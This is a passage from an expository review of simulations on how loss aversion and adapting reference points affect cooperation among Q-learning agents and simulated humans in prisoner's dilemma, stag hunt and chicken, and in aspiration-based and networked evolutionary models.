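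Both human types have Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, with λ = 2.25 and an exponent of 0.88 for gains and losses. The value function cannot change what the aware human does, because that agent compares outcomes it regards as certain and the function preserves their order. Any effect of loss aversion can therefore appear only in the learning human.

The two learners use Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a table of estimates of how good each action is. After every round, the agent updates the entry for what has just happened:

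1. It subtracts its average payoff from the payoff it has just received.
2. It adds its best estimate for the next round, which gives a target.
3. It moves the old entry 1 per cent of the way towards the target.

For example, suppose the entry is 0, the latest payoff is −1, the average is −2 and the best estimate for the next round is 0. The target is then 1, and the entry rises to 0.01.

The AI agent's table records only its own actions. The learning human's table has an entry for each combination of its own action and the opponent's, and the learning human estimates from recent play how likely each of the opponent's actions is. Both learners act at random 30 per cent of the time at first and less often later. All agents also choose almost at random when the values of two actions are within 0.1 of each other.

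Waldner and colleagues report results for three reference points. One follows the agent's own past payoffs, another is the value the agent expects from the game, and the third follows the opponent's past payoffs. The reference points based on past payoffs start at zero and adapt by the rule

new reference point = 0.95 × old reference point + 0.05 × latest payoff.

The reference point adapts quickly compared with the simulations, which lasted 50,000 rounds. An agent that receives −2 in every round has a reference point of about −1 after 14 rounds and −1.9 after 60, so a payoff that first counted as a loss of 2 soon counts as almost neutral.

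### Defection in the prisoner's dilemma

The payoffs T, R, P and S were 0, −1, −2 and −3. In some simulations the learners remembered nothing about earlier rounds, and in others they remembered the last two, which would have let them reward cooperation and punish defection. Nearly every pairing ended in mutual defection in both cases. Two AI agents also defected, so prospect theory did not cause the defection.

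Both exceptions involved the learning human. Without memory, it cooperated about 10 per cent of the time when it faced the aware human and used the opponent's payoffs as its reference point. With memory, two learning humans departed from mutual defection when each used its own past payoffs as its reference point. Waldner and colleagues could not explain either case.

The learner's 10 per cent cooperation rate is hard to attribute to the comparison with the opponent. The aware human always defected, so each act of cooperation lowered the learner's payoff by 1 and raised the opponent's by 2. If the learner cooperates a tenth of the time, the opponent averages −1.8, so mutual defection counts as a small loss. But cooperating with a defector yields −3, which is a larger loss from any reference point.

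Random exploration explains only a little of the cooperation. According to the published settings, the learner acted at random about 3 per cent of the time in the last 5,000 rounds, which would produce cooperation in one or two rounds out of 100. The rule for near ties may explain more. The learner's estimates stayed near zero in these simulations, and if its estimates for the two actions were within 0.1 of each other a fifth of the time, the rule would produce about 10 per cent cooperation. But in the other exception the estimates became very large, so the two cases may have different causes.

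The expected-value reference point rose above 20 for some agents and fell below −30 for others, although every payoff in the game was between −3 and 0. The agent derives it from learned estimates that can drift far from the actual payoffs, so this reference point does not represent anything a person could reasonably expect.

In theory, loss aversion makes it easier to sustain cooperation by threats once players are used to cooperating, but the simulated agents rarely cooperated long enough to benefit.

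### Stag hunt and chicken

The stag hunt had the same payoffs as the example for Shalev's theory (R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0). Most pairings settled on the stag. The aware human chose the stag because it assumed its partner would follow.

Without memory, two AI agents always ended up hunting hares. A learning human that used its expected value as the reference point also hunted hares with an AI agent, but hunted the stag about half the time with another learning human. With memory, two AI agents chose each action about half the time, as did an AI agent paired with a learning human that compared itself with its opponent.

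The learning humans therefore cooperated more than the AI agents, although loss aversion usually makes hunting the stag less attractive. The value function can hardly explain this, since it changed the learning human's preferred action in at most about 0.4 per cent of decisions. The more likely reason is that the learning human, unlike the AI agent, tracks its partner's actions. None of the pairings included a learning human with the same table and beliefs but ordinary payoffs, which would be needed to isolate the effect of prospect theory.

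In theory, an adapting reference point should make loss-averse players keep doing what they are used to, much as fixed expectations do in Dato and colleagues' version of the stag hunt. A player used to hunting hares would need more trust to switch to the stag than a player used to hunting the stag would need to keep hunting it.

In chicken, the payoffs were 1 for driving straight at a driver who swerves, 0 if both swerve, −1 for swerving alone and −10 for a crash. Two aware humans crashed in every round, because each assumed that the other would swerve. Driving straight worked better against the learners, which had to swerve. Most pairs of learners without memory settled into one swerving and the other driving straight.

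In some pairs of learners with memory, each swerved about 80 per cent of the time, and in others about 60 per cent. If they had chosen independently, they would have crashed in 4 and 16 per cent of rounds respectively, and lost an average of 0.4 and 1.6 per round. Yet when reference points followed past payoffs, the learners' average payoffs were close to zero. This suggests that they used their memory to avoid driving straight at the same time.

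Prospect theory changed more of the learning human's decisions here, over 7 per cent in some pairings, but the unexpected patterns did not appear in the pairings with the most changes. Loss aversion could also have only a small effect with these payoffs. A player without it should swerve unless the other player is more than 90 per cent likely to swerve. With a reference point of zero and Tversky and Kahneman's value function, that threshold rises only to 94 per cent. Neither the AI agent nor the learning human had a clear overall advantage.

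### From simulated learners to people

In the simulation, adapting reference points are not enough on their own to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, at least with these learning rules. Waldner and colleagues present their model as an early framework for comparing preferences, not as a prediction of how people and AI systems will behave.

No people took part, and every simulated person had the same λ and curvature. The simulations therefore cannot show whether cooperation rises or falls with loss aversion, or how it would vary in a population where many people are loss tolerant. The AI agents are also much simpler than current AI systems, since each is a small table of estimates for a single game.

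People also learn at a different pace from the simulated agents. Kuper-Smith and Korn's participants played 60 rounds with each partner. Over that many rounds, a simulated agent's estimate would move less than halfway towards a fixed target, even if the agent updated it every round.

The settings of the learning rule can matter as much as the agents' preferences. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), two ordinary Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma may reach high cooperation, low cooperation or none, depending on how fast they learn and how heavily they weight future rewards. Waldner and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, so their results, both with and without prospect theory, might differ at another rate.

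### Aspirations as reference points

Some models use the reference point more simply, as an aspiration level that determines whether a player is satisfied. Suppose two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2 repeat their last action if it earned at least their aspiration level, and otherwise switch. If they aspire to 4, mutual defection earns each of them only 3, so both switch to cooperation, which earns them 5, and keep cooperating. If one player exploits the other, the exploited player switches to defection, and the round after that both cooperate. If they aspire to only 2.5, mutual defectors never change, while at an aspiration of 6 even mutual cooperators keep switching.

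Loss aversion matters if players respond more strongly to a shortfall than to an equal surplus. Suppose a player switches with probability 1/(1 + e^v), where v is the value of the last payoff when the aspiration level is the reference point. Without curvature, the long-run percentages of cooperative choices are:

| Aspiration level | No loss aversion (λ = 1) | Loss aversion (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
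| 2.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 53 | 59 |
| 6 | 50 | 50 |

At an aspiration of 4, loss aversion makes players abandon mutual defection sooner without making them less content with mutual cooperation. At 6, it makes them abandon both sooner. In the repeated game with threats, loss aversion also helped cooperation most reliably when the reference point lay between P and R.

In simulations on networks, cooperation also tends to be highest at moderate aspirations. In *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2012), satisfied players keep their strategy and dissatisfied ones may copy a neighbour. Intermediate aspirations produced the most cooperation, and suitable ones let cooperators outnumber defectors even from a very unfavourable start. In *Role of aspiration-induced migration in cooperation* (2011), players instead move away when their payoff falls short of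 their aspiration. Cooperation was highest at a particular aspiration level on random networks, small-world networks (which combine local links with a few long-distance ones) and scale-free networks (where a few hubs have very many links).

In *Evolution of cooperation in enterprise resource-sharing networks with dynamic participation*, Liu, Pi and colleagues (2026) simulated firms that play a version of chicken with their neighbours, in which each firm either shares its resources or keeps them. A firm that earns less than it aspires to becomes more likely to switch between taking part and sitting out. Firms that take part either copy neighbours that earn more or follow the local majority, and they use Q-learning to choose between the two.

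Intermediate aspirations again led to the most participation and cooperation. The option of sitting out also limited the decline in cooperation when sharing was expensive. A firm's position in the network should matter, because firms add up their payoffs from all their active neighbours, and those with more partners can meet the same aspiration more easily. A shortfall raises the chance of switching exactly as much as an equal surplus lowers it, so the model includes a reference point but not loss aversion.

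Aspirations can also support cooperation without a network. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) studied a public goods game in which players contribute different amounts and everyone interacts with everyone else. They proved that cooperation cannot rise above a certain ceiling if players learn only by copying others who earn more. Defectors earn more than cooperators in the same group, so these players tend to copy defection. They also showed that players with aspirations can exceed the ceiling. A player who aspires to more than the payoff from mutual defection may stop defecting even when nobody else earns more.

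*Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* (2023), however, reports both smooth and abrupt changes in cooperation as the aspiration level varies. Its model also leaves out network structure.

### Loss aversion in evolving populations

Sawa and Wu (2018), in *Prospect dynamics and loss dominance*, added loss aversion to an evolutionary model. Members of a finite population meet at random, and a member who is reconsidering their strategy compares the payoff from each option with a reference point. Sawa and Wu asked which equilibrium is stochastically stable, meaning that the population spends almost all its time there in the long run if mistakes are rare.

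In standard models of this kind, the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable in games with two players and two actions. Sawa and Wu found that this is not guaranteed when players are loss averse. It is still guaranteed, for any λ and any type of reference point, if the risk-dominant action also has the better worst-case payoff.

In the stag hunt, hunting hares always has the better worst-case payoff. If it is also risk dominant, cooperation disappears in the long run. If hunting stag is risk dominant, their condition does not guarantee that cooperation will survive. For example, in the earlier stag hunt with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2 and r = 4, any λ above 2 makes hunting hares the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either action.

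Loss aversion has a more favourable effect in a model where the game can change. Mengesha, Sun and Roy (2025), in *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms*, argue that people in the same material situation may treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken, depending on their norms. In their model, players choose actions noisily according to prospect-theoretic values, and the population moves towards types of game that bring higher material payoffs.

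Mengesha and colleagues found that risk aversion pushes populations in uncertain environments towards competitive, nearly zero-sum games, unless loss aversion is strong enough to make cooperative outcomes more attractive. The result concerns which game a society comes to play, so it does not contradict the finding that loss aversion can discourage cooperation within a given stag hunt. It also depends on how precisely players choose, since moderately noisy players cooperated more than very precise ones.

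To check the role of the network, Mengesha and colleagues simulated 200 agents who could choose new games and replace their links, preferring partners with similar incomes. The populations moved towards the same types of game as they did without a network, but varied more and depended more on early events. The main result therefore does not seem to require a particular network, although they ran each simulation only ten times.

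In other models, a player's position in the network largely determines how much their attitude matters. Yu, Sheng and Wang (2026), in *Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference*, studied a game whose players have no reference point. Cooperators pay a cost c to give others a benefit b, and they sometimes punish defectors. After each round, a random player copies a neighbour, judging the neighbour's uncertain payoff by the player's own attitude to risk. Because punishment makes defection the risky action, risk aversion favours cooperation.

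When everyone interacts with everyone else, only the population's average attitude to risk matters, but on a star network, where many players are linked only to a central one, only the central player's attitude matters. If punishment is severe, costs cooperators nothing and occurs half the time, cooperation can spread on a large star when b is more than 6c and the central player is risk neutral, or when b is more than 3c and that player is as risk averse as the model allows.

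Comparing oneself with others can also either hinder or help cooperation. In *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) let a player's success depend on both their own and their neighbours' payoffs, again without extra weight on losses. When a player drops out, a more successful neighbour's strategy is more likely to replace theirs. When neighbours' gains moderately reduced a player's own success, much as they would for someone who uses other people's payoffs as a reference point, cooperators had to provide a larger benefit for cooperation to spread. When neighbours' gains added to a player's success, a smaller benefit was enough.

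The effect had the same direction on regular, small-world and scale-free networks, but scale-free networks required the largest benefit. On scale-free networks, a single player who made such comparisons could noticeably change the required benefit if that player was a hub, but made little difference if they had few links.
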